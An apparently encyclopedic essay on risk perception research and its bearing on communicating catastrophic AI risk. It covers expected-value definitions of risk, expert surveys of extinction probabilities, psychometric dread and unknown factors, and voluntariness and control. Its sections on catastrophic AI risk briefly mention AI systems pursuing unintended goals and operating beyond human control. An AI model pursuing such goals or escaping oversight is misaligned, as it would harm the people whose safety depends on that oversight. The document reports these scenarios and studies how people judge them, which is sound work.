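# Risk Perception Research and Communication about Catastrophic AI Risk

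## Risk perception and the problem of warning about AI catastrophe

Risk perception research is the study of how people judge danger. It began in the 1970s, when psychologists tried to explain why the public feared some hazards, such as nuclear power, far more than experts' estimates seemed to warrant, and worried little about others that killed more people. Much of the work follows the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that health and safety regulators need to understand how people think about risk, because otherwise well-meant policies may fail.

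Risk communication, a neighbouring field, concerns how experts, institutions and the people who face a danger exchange information and views about it. Both fields grew up around hazards such as reactors, pesticides and chemical plants. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much stranger case. A number of prominent researchers and company leaders warn that it could kill people on a vast scale or end human control over the future. Many members of the public share the worry, according to a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Other specialists think the warnings are overblown. Findings about reactors may not carry over to a hazard like this, and the word "risk" itself causes some of the difficulty.

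### Risk as probability times harm

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers and risk analysts usually mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When the harm is measured in deaths, this is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear plants, and notes that some analysts accept no other definition.

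Two cases from the same entry show how multiplying probability by deaths works. An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths. An activity with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty people has an expected toll of 0.0005. By this measure, the second activity is half as risky. Many sensible people would still choose the first because it cannot kill fifty people at once, and the calculation does not account for that preference.

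The difficulty grows with the stakes. About eight billion people are alive. A 5 per cent chance of killing all of them has an expected toll of 400 million, which is also the toll of an event that is certain to kill 400 million. The products match, although humanity survives the certain disaster and may not survive the gamble. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the product on just this ground. It equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and they preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence. On their account a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. If s stands for a scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage, the risk is the whole set of answers,

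R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

and no single number can stand in for it. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that any list of accidents is incomplete, so Kaplan and Garrick added one more category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. That category matters a good deal for AI, where nobody has a parts list of the ways things could go wrong. Their approach is still in use: the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) also characterises a risk by the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios together.

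Even a full list of scenarios omits things that people care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, dropping a brick on a person differs morally from dropping one off a tall building without looking, and a probability calculation does not obviously capture the difference. It matters who creates a danger and with what intention, since that determines whom to blame. It also matters whether the people in danger agreed to it and how the risk is distributed among them. Exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death has a lower expected toll (0.9 deaths) than exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance (1.0), so minimising expected deaths would mean singling out the one person.

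A small number of companies build the most advanced AI systems, but any danger those systems pose falls on everyone, including people who never use them and were never consulted. A person who calls AI "very risky" may be objecting to that arrangement rather than estimating a probability. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) recalled one of the earliest findings in risk perception research, that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about its "risk". One possible reason is that laypeople give more weight to the potential for catastrophe. Fischhoff considered the size of that potential a scientific question and the weight it should get a matter of public policy.

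### A catastrophe with no accident record

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers set different minimums for what counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Possible causes of catastrophe include people using AI to make a biological weapon and AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended.

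A road-safety engineer can closely estimate next year's death rate by dividing last year's deaths by the miles driven. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrated with a lottery basket. On their scale, someone who gives an event a probability of 10 per cent is as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They thought such numbers entirely legitimate for one-time events, and argued that people who lack data have nothing else to use. That seems right, but a listener who hears "10 per cent" stated like a road statistic will easily mistake a degree of belief for a measured rate.

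The evidence behind the belief is indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knowledge of risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Using material published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted a specialist who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

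Some estimates of catastrophic risk come from people who work at AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from people who run them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a similar estimate from one of Amodei's employees, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the period as ten years.

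These people have inside knowledge of the systems, but their salaries and reputations also depend on the technology. It is hard to say whether that makes them more or less inclined to warn the public, since a warning can scare customers off but can also advertise how powerful a product is. *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had already observed that those keenest to communicate about a risk often have the strongest interest in the decision. The nuclear industry's experts had such interests too, but outsiders could at least check how often a given valve or pump failed, and they have much less to check with AI.

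### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers at least three groups in this debate. AI researchers build and study the systems. Forecasters specialise in estimating the probability of future events, and anyone can check their accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes capability forecasts developed with one such group, the Forecasting Research Institute. Risk analysts such as Kaplan, Garrick and Paté-Cornell know how to break an accident into scenarios and assign a probability to each. Some studies use the word more broadly. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 "AI experts" from industry, academia, government and the community.

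None of these groups is expert in the whole subject. In *Risk*, a guide for the National Research Council's committee, Fischhoff remarked that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople on any part of a risk debate outside their training. An AI researcher may know exactly how a model learns but have no special knowledge of how governments behave in an emergency, and the chance of catastrophe depends on both.

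Experts also disagree about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises the results of a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, but some answers were high enough to raise the mean to 16.2 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought they came from the perspective of people who already believe in the threat, Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

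A team at University College London suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, so it surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether those voices were representative (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, answers "Our survey suggests not". However, the survey took place in the summer of 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both results can be right, since a person may expect AI to do more good than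 harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

Reviews of the evidence have not settled the matter either. In October 2026, a month after the Anthropic employee's estimate made the news, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. Anyone who writes "experts believe" about AI catastrophe should therefore specify which experts they mean and what question those experts answered.

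### From correct numbers to partnership

In a 1995 essay, Fischhoff sorted twenty years of experts' attempts to talk to the public about danger into stages, each with a slogan for the one thing experts believed they had to do. He wrote as a participant and admitted that his account was speculative, since nobody had documented the history systematically.

Experts on a hazard start out believing that they only have to get the numbers right. They work quietly on making the technology safe, which is often enough because many hazards attract no attention. If a hazard does become an issue, their silence looks suspicious, so they release the numbers much as the analysts produced them. Confused readers add uncertainty of their own, and suspicious readers adjust the estimate up or down to correct for the bias they expect. The experts then try to explain what the numbers mean, including how uncertain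 they are, but an audience that has only heard confident experts may mistake this admission for evasion. Fischhoff and colleagues addressed this problem with what they called the mental models approach. Researchers diagram the factors that create and control a hazard, find out what people already believe about those factors, and write a message that fills gaps and corrects mistakes.

When explanation fails, experts argue that the risk of their technology is no greater than one people already accept. Fischhoff thought this argument disingenuous as well as unpopular, because people accept risks for the sake of benefits and can reasonably refuse a small risk that brings them nothing. One guide to risk comparisons carried a warning, in capital letters, that using its table could severely damage a user's credibility. A better argument is that the technology is a good deal for the people who live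 with it. To make that argument, experts also have to study benefits and compensation, and to deal with the effects of wording. For example, a health programme sounds more attractive when it is described by the number of lives it will save than by the number that will still be lost.

In the next stage, experts learn to treat people with respect. People want this partly because they fear that those who look down on them will also shut them out of the decision. Politeness alone can look like an attempt to soften opposition, so the following stage is partnership, in which experts ask people early what they know and what concerns them, and give them a role in the decision. For example, the neighbours of a factory might join a standing advisory committee. Fischhoff hoped that such relationships would raise concern where a danger warrants it and, where a danger is minor, reduce its social amplification,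 the strengthening of a risk signal as people and institutions pass it on. The list ends with "All of the above" because no stage replaces the ones before it, and partners still need correct numbers.

Warnings about AI don't fit this sequence well. It starts with a number that experts can at least try to get right, but AI experts still disagree about whether such a number means anything. Comparisons between risks now serve a different purpose. Fischhoff's industrial managers used familiar risks to calm people down, whereas the statement that hundreds of prominent figures signed in 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a reason to act. Part of Fischhoff's objection still holds, because knowing that two dangers are alike tells people little about what to do. Partnership is easiest to picture between a single plant and a definite set of neighbours,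 and it is much less clear what it would involve when the risk affects everyone.

The National Research Council's 1989 report had already moved away from one-way messages by defining risk communication as an "interactive process of exchange", in which people and organisations share both facts and opinions. By the report's standard, communication succeeds if it raises people's understanding and satisfies them that they are adequately informed "within the limits of available knowledge", whether or not they adopt the communicator's opinion. Successful communication may not end a conflict, because people want different things. Fischhoff hoped for "fewer, but better conflicts". The report addresses its recommendations to government agencies and large corporations, so its advice on procedure suits an AI company better than a lone researcher who resigns and gives interviews, but its test of success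 applies to both.

This raises the questions of what explains people's judgments of AI risk and what a communicator may do with that knowledge. Knowing which features of a hazard frighten people can help someone describe it more clearly, or just frighten them. In his guide for the committee, Fischhoff concedes that research on communication can also serve manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment. His remedy is to make the research equally available to all sides so that they can detect the attempt. The committee was wary of officials who go beyond informing people and try to influence them, and it wanted officials to seek approval through the democratic process when a case seems to call for unusually strong advocacy. *Risk analysis*, also published in 1989, rules out "luring people into accepting risks that they fear". Someone who wants to warn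 about AI faces the opposite temptation, to lure people into fearing a risk whose probability nobody can check.

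## How dread and the unknown shape judgments of risk

The best-known account of what people mean by "risky" began with a questionnaire that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, gave to members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Later researchers have used much the same method. They choose a list of hazards, ask people to rate each one, average the ratings across people and reduce the averages to a few factors. They then test how well the factors predict how risky people find each hazard and how strongly they want the danger reduced. Studies using this method found that dread was the main component of perceived risk. Dread might also explain why people fear AI, since human extinction is an especially dreadful prospect, but whether the method supports that conclusion depends on the details of each step.

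### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The original list had thirty activities and technologies, from swimming and bicycles to surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only how much each item benefits society, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this research, describes how the participants judging risk put the items in order, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

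Both groups then said whether each item's current level of risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to become. The instructions mentioned legislation as the kind of action an unacceptable risk requires, so the answers also roughly measure how much regulation people want.

Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales describing the kind of danger it poses. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online in 2013 with the same thirty items and nearly the same wording. The table shows what the ends of each scale mean and the average ratings the 2013 participants gave nuclear power and motor vehicles.

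| Characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Timing of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Knowledge among people exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Knowledge among scientists | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Personal control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
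| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Deaths at a time | one (chronic) | many (catastrophic) | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Dread | people can think about it calmly | people dread it at gut level | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, but nuclear power has the more worrying rating in all nine rows. Participants also gave it a higher overall risk score, 64 compared with 50 for cars.

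### From nine scales to two factors

Averaging gives each hazard nine ratings, many of which are correlated. For example, participants in the early studies tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method for reducing such correlated ratings to a small number of underlying scores, called factors, from which one could reconstruct most of the original ratings.

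An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a group of people rate five hazards on three of the scales, with these averages:

| Invented hazard | Catastrophic | Dread | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock climbing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Food additives | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bus travel | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chemical plant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Any two of these columns have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship. When k scales all correlate with one another at r, the largest factor accounts for 1 + (k − 1)r of the k units of variance. Here it accounts for 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 of 3 units, or 80 per cent. One factor can therefore replace the three scales and keep most of the information. Each scale's correlation with the factor, called its loading, is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. A fourth scale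 that did not correlate with these three, perhaps newness, would form a second factor on its own.

The analyst then has to name the factor, and "dread" would be a natural choice here, although two of the three scales are about deaths. Combining the scales also hides differences between hazards. A hazard's score on this factor depends on the average of its three ratings, which is 6 for the reactor, 5 for the chemical plant and 3 for everything else. Climbing, additives and buses therefore get the same score, even though climbing is the deadliest of them, additives cause the most dread and a bus crash kills the most people at once.

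In the 1978 data, two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the nine scales. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, who reprint the loadings, Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The dread scale loaded on both, at 0.67 and 0.60, so the factors did not divide neatly into dread and the unknown. Those names came into use in later studies, in which the scales divided more cleanly.

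The standard version of the result comes from Slovic, who in 1987 reported two factors from an analysis of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. One, dread risk, grouped hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, that they feared at gut level, and whose risks and benefits fell on different people. The other, unknown risk, grouped hazards that people saw as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread risk was the strongest predictor of laypeople's judgments. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation.

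Slovic also compared how four groups ranked the original thirty hazards. The League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power 1st. Members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people, put it 8th, and experts on risk put it 20th. The experts' judgments of risk followed estimated annual deaths so closely that, according to *Rating the Risks*, the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing. Their judgments were unrelated to any of the nine scales. Laypeople's judgments were only moderately related to annual deaths.

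A hazard's death toll in a typical year doesn't show how many people it could kill in a disastrous one. *Rating the Risks* reports that when laypeople estimated how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of the answers were above 10,000, and over a quarter were 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. *Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster accounts for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. Disaster potential explains much less about the other hazards, since few of them could cause a disaster. Catastrophic AI risk is an extreme version of the nuclear case, because all of the expected harm lies in the disastrous year.

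### Repeating the study

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 75 who had read the instructions properly. They acknowledge that samples this small allowed only a loose comparison of the old and new factors. The overall rankings changed little between 1978 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit.

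Two factors again accounted for most of the variance (84 per cent), but the dread factor's share rose from 21 to 37 per cent while the other factor's share fell from 59 to 47. Lack of control now loaded mainly on the dread factor, and involuntariness loaded about equally on both. Nuclear power had dropped to 10th out of thirty on the unknown factor but was still near the extreme on dread, which suggests that a technology can become familiar without becoming much less dreaded.

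Surprisingly, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky, and the effect was about as large as that of dread in the opposite direction. This makes sense because handguns and smoking, whose dangers everybody understands, rank near the top of the list. But it gives some reason to doubt that AI will frighten people because it is new and mysterious. However, when Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, newer hazards seemed riskier. Estimates from nine overlapping scales and thirty data points are unstable, so it would be unwise to base a communication strategy on the effect of newness in either direction.

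The link between perceived risk and the demand for safety had also weakened. In 1978 the correlation was 0.75 among people who had judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with thirty hazards. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average participants hardly wanted them any safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that part of the reason is confidence in science, since their participants thought that scientists understood all thirty risks well. Nobody can say that scientists understand the risk of an AI catastrophe well, so the old link might still hold there. A campaign that relies on fear of AI to build support for regulation would need evidence that it does.

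The thirty hazards were a small set that researchers had chosen by hand. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) built a much larger one, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk. They used a mixture of human votes and software to select words that could plausibly name a risk from more than 10,000 nouns and verbs. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the sources are, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. Together the nine scales predicted 81.8 per cent of the variance in the average risk ratings. The researchers tested each prediction on sources they had not used to fit the model, so the figure is more impressive than a similar one from thirty hazards.

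The two factors did less well than the nine scales. Across the thousand hazards, two components again covered almost 80 per cent of the variation in the scales, but most of this came from the first. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, so the structure looks more like one main dimension and several minor ones than the well-known map with two axes. The first component correlated with perceived risk at 0.82 and included dread and fatality. However, some of the scales that should have belonged to the unknown factor, including newness, were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second.

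Hussain and colleagues also predicted the risk ratings without asking anyone about dread or control, using word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a long list of numbers. A model trained on free associations, the words that people think of when they see another word, predicted 74.9 per cent of the variance. Adding a model trained on web text raised this to 79.4 per cent, about as much as the nine scales predicted. The scales and the free associations together predicted 91.0 per cent. The scales therefore leave out something that people take into account, and a model can predict much of the variation in people's risk ratings from the hazards' names alone.

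*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined the structure using surveys of the American public about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatality formed one factor, and the two scales about knowledge formed another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure did not reliably belong to either, and in two cases they formed a third factor. These results concern differences between people rating the same thing, whereas the 1978 study and the Basel norms concern differences between hazards. Even if hazards rated deadlier on average are also more dreaded on average, the people who think mpox especially deadly may not be the ones who dread it most.

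### What averaging hides

Averages are easier to predict than the people who produced them. Suppose, to invent another example, that each rating is the sum of a value that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Across hazards, the shared values for dread and for riskiness have a correlation of 0.9. The personal deviations have three times the variance of the shared values, and the deviations on one scale have nothing to do with those on the other. If researchers average the ratings of n people, the correlation between dread and riskiness is

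0.9 / (1 + 3/n).

The correlation comes to 0.225 for a single person and 0.87 for the average of 100 people. Squaring these figures shows that the share of variance explained rises from 5 per cent to 76 per cent. It rises because averaging cancels out the disagreements between people, not because anyone's judgment has become more predictable. In reality, someone who finds nuclear power unusually dreadful probably also finds it unusually risky, which would make the contrast smaller.

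People disagree widely in real data. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement among their participants with a coefficient that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For perceived risk it was 0.37. With 33 raters, this means an average correlation of about 0.35 between any two people's rankings, far below the 0.83 between the averages of two studies done 35 years apart. Agreement was also low on eight of the nine scales, between 0.24 and 0.42, but reached 0.76 on scientific knowledge. In 1978 the coefficient for perceived risk was 0.50, perhaps because those participants were members of one civic organisation and their husbands, who had more in common than people recruited online. Fox-Glassman and Weber cite a 1997 warning by Marris and colleagues that averages probably make individuals look more consistent than they are.

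The same caution applies to the 81.8 per cent from Basel. By division, about 150 people rated the riskiness of each source and about 47 rated it on each scale. The two sets of ratings came from separate samples, so the data cannot show how well a person's dread predicts that person's own judgment of risk. Because the figure describes hazards, a campaigner cannot use it to explain why a particular listener is unmoved by a warning about AI.

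Averaging may also explain part of the strange result for handguns. Fox-Glassman and Weber took a geometric mean of how much safer people wanted each item to be. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer (a factor of 10) and another would accept them at ten times the present risk (a factor of 0.1), the geometric mean is 1, which is also the score for "acceptable as it is". Such cancellation seems likely to matter for an issue that divides Americans as much as guns do, but it cannot fully explain the result, because two-thirds of all the judgments in the study were "acceptable". Opinion on AI may be just as divided. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a minority of very high estimates raised the mean probability of catastrophe to more than three times the median, and an average rating of AI's riskiness could be equally unrepresentative.

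### Whether dread is a feeling

Most of the scales in the dread factor are about a hazard's consequences rather than people's emotions. Even on the dread scale, participants rate how people in general react to a risk, so they can give the highest rating while feeling calm themselves. In the 2013 data, average dread correlated at 0.75 with the fatality of a mishap and at 0.68 with the potential to kill many people at once. We cannot tell from ratings like these whether the deadliness of hazards causes fear or whether fear makes hazards seem deadly.

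In the doctoral thesis *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested whether the dread factor measures emotion or severity. In the study, 1,838 people from 28 countries answered questionnaires about dread, some worded neutrally and some emotionally. If the dread factor mainly measures emotion, the emotional wording should change the answers. It made no difference to estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mostly an unemotional measure of severity, and that the emotional part is a separate factor related to control and choice. The same two characteristics also separated from the dread factor in some of the COVID-19 and mpox data, which makes the conclusion more credible. However, a few emotive words in a questionnaire are a weak way to arouse fear, and stronger emotions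 might have changed the estimates of severity too.

Dread seems to depend more on how bad a single event could be than on the yearly death toll. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed averaged ratings that Slovic and his colleagues had collected from 175 people, using 84 of the original 90 items. The number of deaths people expected in an average year predicted perceived risk well (standardised coefficient 0.37) but barely predicted dread (0.05). Gregory and Mendelsohn inferred that making a technology statistically safer may do little to reduce dread. However, expected deaths did predict dread (0.23) when they recoded the ratings into three broad levels, so the finding is less solid than it looks.

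Threats to future generations were the strongest predictor of both dread and perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's main analysis. This may be relevant to AI, since extinction would leave no future generations. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed or thought economically useful, as if they subtracted the benefits before answering. The affect heuristic, in which people judge both risks and benefits by whether a thing feels good or bad, would produce the same pattern.

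Emotion has a somewhat larger role in the Basel data than Griffiths gave it. Hussain and colleagues correlated existing ratings of words' emotional qualities, such as how much fear or joy they convey, with perceived risk. The average absolute correlation was 0.40. It fell by 0.25 after they accounted for the nine scales, so the scales capture most of the emotional signal but not all of it. This doesn't refute Griffiths, since words for deadly things are bound to be unpleasant. On balance, the evidence suggests that the dread factor mainly measures severity and picks up emotion indirectly. A high dread score for an AI catastrophe might therefore mean only that the raters understood the description. It would not show that they were afraid or that fear had distorted their judgment.

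A more direct test keeps the facts about a hazard the same and removes its name. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply that would cut carbon emissions. Grist, an environmental news site, describes the task as an online game in which players moved sliders for six energy sources and saw how many people might die from pollution or accidents. *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment* (Dove, 2019) reports that all the players also saw how many deaths the worst past accident with each technology had caused. About half saw the names of the sources, while the others saw only "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on.

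The players who saw the names gave nuclear power a 6.6 percentage point smaller share of the electricity mix than those who didn't. Grist equates the difference to 40 reactors. Abdulla and colleagues attribute it to dread, which they estimate led people to choose 40 per cent less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would have.

The experiment is good evidence that the name matters and that death statistics alone will not persuade people to support nuclear power. It is weaker evidence that dread explains the effect, because "nuclear" also brings to mind radioactive waste, weapons and expensive construction projects, which death counts don't include. Someone could reject a reactor for those reasons without any gut-level fear. Dread probably accounts for part of the 6.6 points, but the experiment cannot show how much.

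It would be hard to run the same experiment on AI catastrophe. Both groups of players need the same trustworthy figures for deaths, so that only the name differs, and no such figures exist for AI. If people reacted more strongly to "artificial intelligence" than to an unnamed technology with a stated 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, they might be responding to the name, or they might have a different estimate of the probability.

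### Where artificial intelligence fits

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 risk sources in the Basel Risk Norms. Hussain and colleagues mention it as an example of the range they covered, but they do not discuss its ratings or how it ranks among the other risks. They finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, so the ratings predate the public launch of ChatGPT. Participants also rated words and short phrases without any context, so their ratings of "artificial intelligence" do not specifically measure how they perceive catastrophic AI risk. Some may have thought of lost jobs, and others of killer robots.

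The wording of the scales suggests that a danger that could kill everyone belongs at the top for catastrophic potential and fatality, and most people would presumably rate it high on dread. But the scales leave little room to show how much worse it is than other hazards. Nuclear power scored 5.97 for catastrophic potential in 2013, so extinction could score only about one point higher, although it would kill billions of people rather than thousands.

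An AI catastrophe would also score high on the scales for newness and lack of scientific knowledge. The older data offer little guidance on such a hazard, because Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought that science had a fairly good understanding of all thirty hazards they rated. The least understood, food colouring, scored only 3.23 out of 7 for lack of scientific knowledge. A model that fits these hazards may fail badly on one that scientists say they do not understand.

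The questionnaire is even less suited to a permanent loss of human control. Several of its scales concern death, but people could lose control of their future without dying. A participant who took that possibility seriously would have no obvious way to answer the question about how many people the risk kills at once.

The nine scales also don't measure how likely people think the disaster is. The severity scale measures only how likely they think a mishap is to be fatal once it has happened. This omission matters little for cars or surgery, because nobody doubts that car crashes and surgical deaths occur. But much of the argument about AI is over whether the catastrophe could happen at all. Two people could agree that a machine takeover would be fatal, new, dreadful and uncontrollable, and rate it identically on every scale, even if one expects it within ten years and the other thinks it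 is science fiction.

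## Familiarity and control in judgments of AI

The psychometric questionnaires were a response to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to work out, without asking people, how much risk they will accept. Starr compared accident records with estimates of the benefits of various activities. He used an approach known as revealed preference, which assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit, so the risks people had lived with would show which risks they find acceptable. The most famous result was that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. If that is right, the public should be far stricter about a future AI system that nobody can opt out of than about a chatbot that people choose to use.

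### Where the factor of 1,000 came from

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data. Starr had plotted risk against benefit and drawn one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The curves lay about three orders of magnitude apart, and on both, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit. But the involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out, they found that involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the power 1.8.

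Curves with such different exponents cannot stay a fixed distance apart. If B is the benefit, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is proportional to

B^1.8 / B^6 = B^−4.2.

If the ratio is 1,000 at some level of benefit, it is about 54 at twice that benefit, and the curves cross at roughly five times the benefit. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger matter to people, but they called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative. Counting driving as involuntary is also odd, since Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants placed motor vehicles towards the voluntary end of the scale.

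The main objection is that acceptance can't be inferred from behaviour at all. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is. Someone who doesn't know about a risk, or cannot afford to avoid it, has not accepted it. Starr took the growth of car travel as a sign that people had come to find its risk acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation, so many people may simply have become able to buy a car. The same caution applies to AI. More than a billion people use it, which shows that they find it useful, but not that they have accepted a chance of extinction or even thought about one.

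### Feeling in control

Later research supports the direction of Starr's claim but not the number. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, gives the example of using a phone while driving, which frightens people more when the driver in the next car does it than when they do it themselves. In the list, control can be physical, such as steering a car, or a feeling of controlling a process, which people may get from voting or speaking at a public hearing.

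Familiarity can also reduce fear of a danger that is still there. In 2000, when mad cow disease had just appeared in a handful of German cows, a poll found that 85 per cent of Germans considered it a serious threat to public health. In Britain, where people had lived with the disease for 14 years and it had killed more than 100 of them, only 40 per cent agreed. News coverage and confidence in the authorities may have differed too, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

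People who feel in control may also expect a danger to fall on somebody else. AI surveys show this optimism, although they do not show that control causes it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults how risky AI will be for society, for the average American and for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged about 3.5 for society, 3.2 for the average American and 2.8 for oneself. The last two averages should be about equal in a representative sample, because the participants are themselves the average Americans. In the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap, with 40 per cent expecting AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years but only 31 per cent expecting a negative effect on themselves.

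Control is only one possible explanation. People know their own lives better than the average American's, and they hear about AI's harms to strangers mainly from the news. A study could isolate the effect of control by varying it while keeping the danger the same, for instance by asking people to compare their chance of a car crash with the average person's, first as a driver and then as a passenger.

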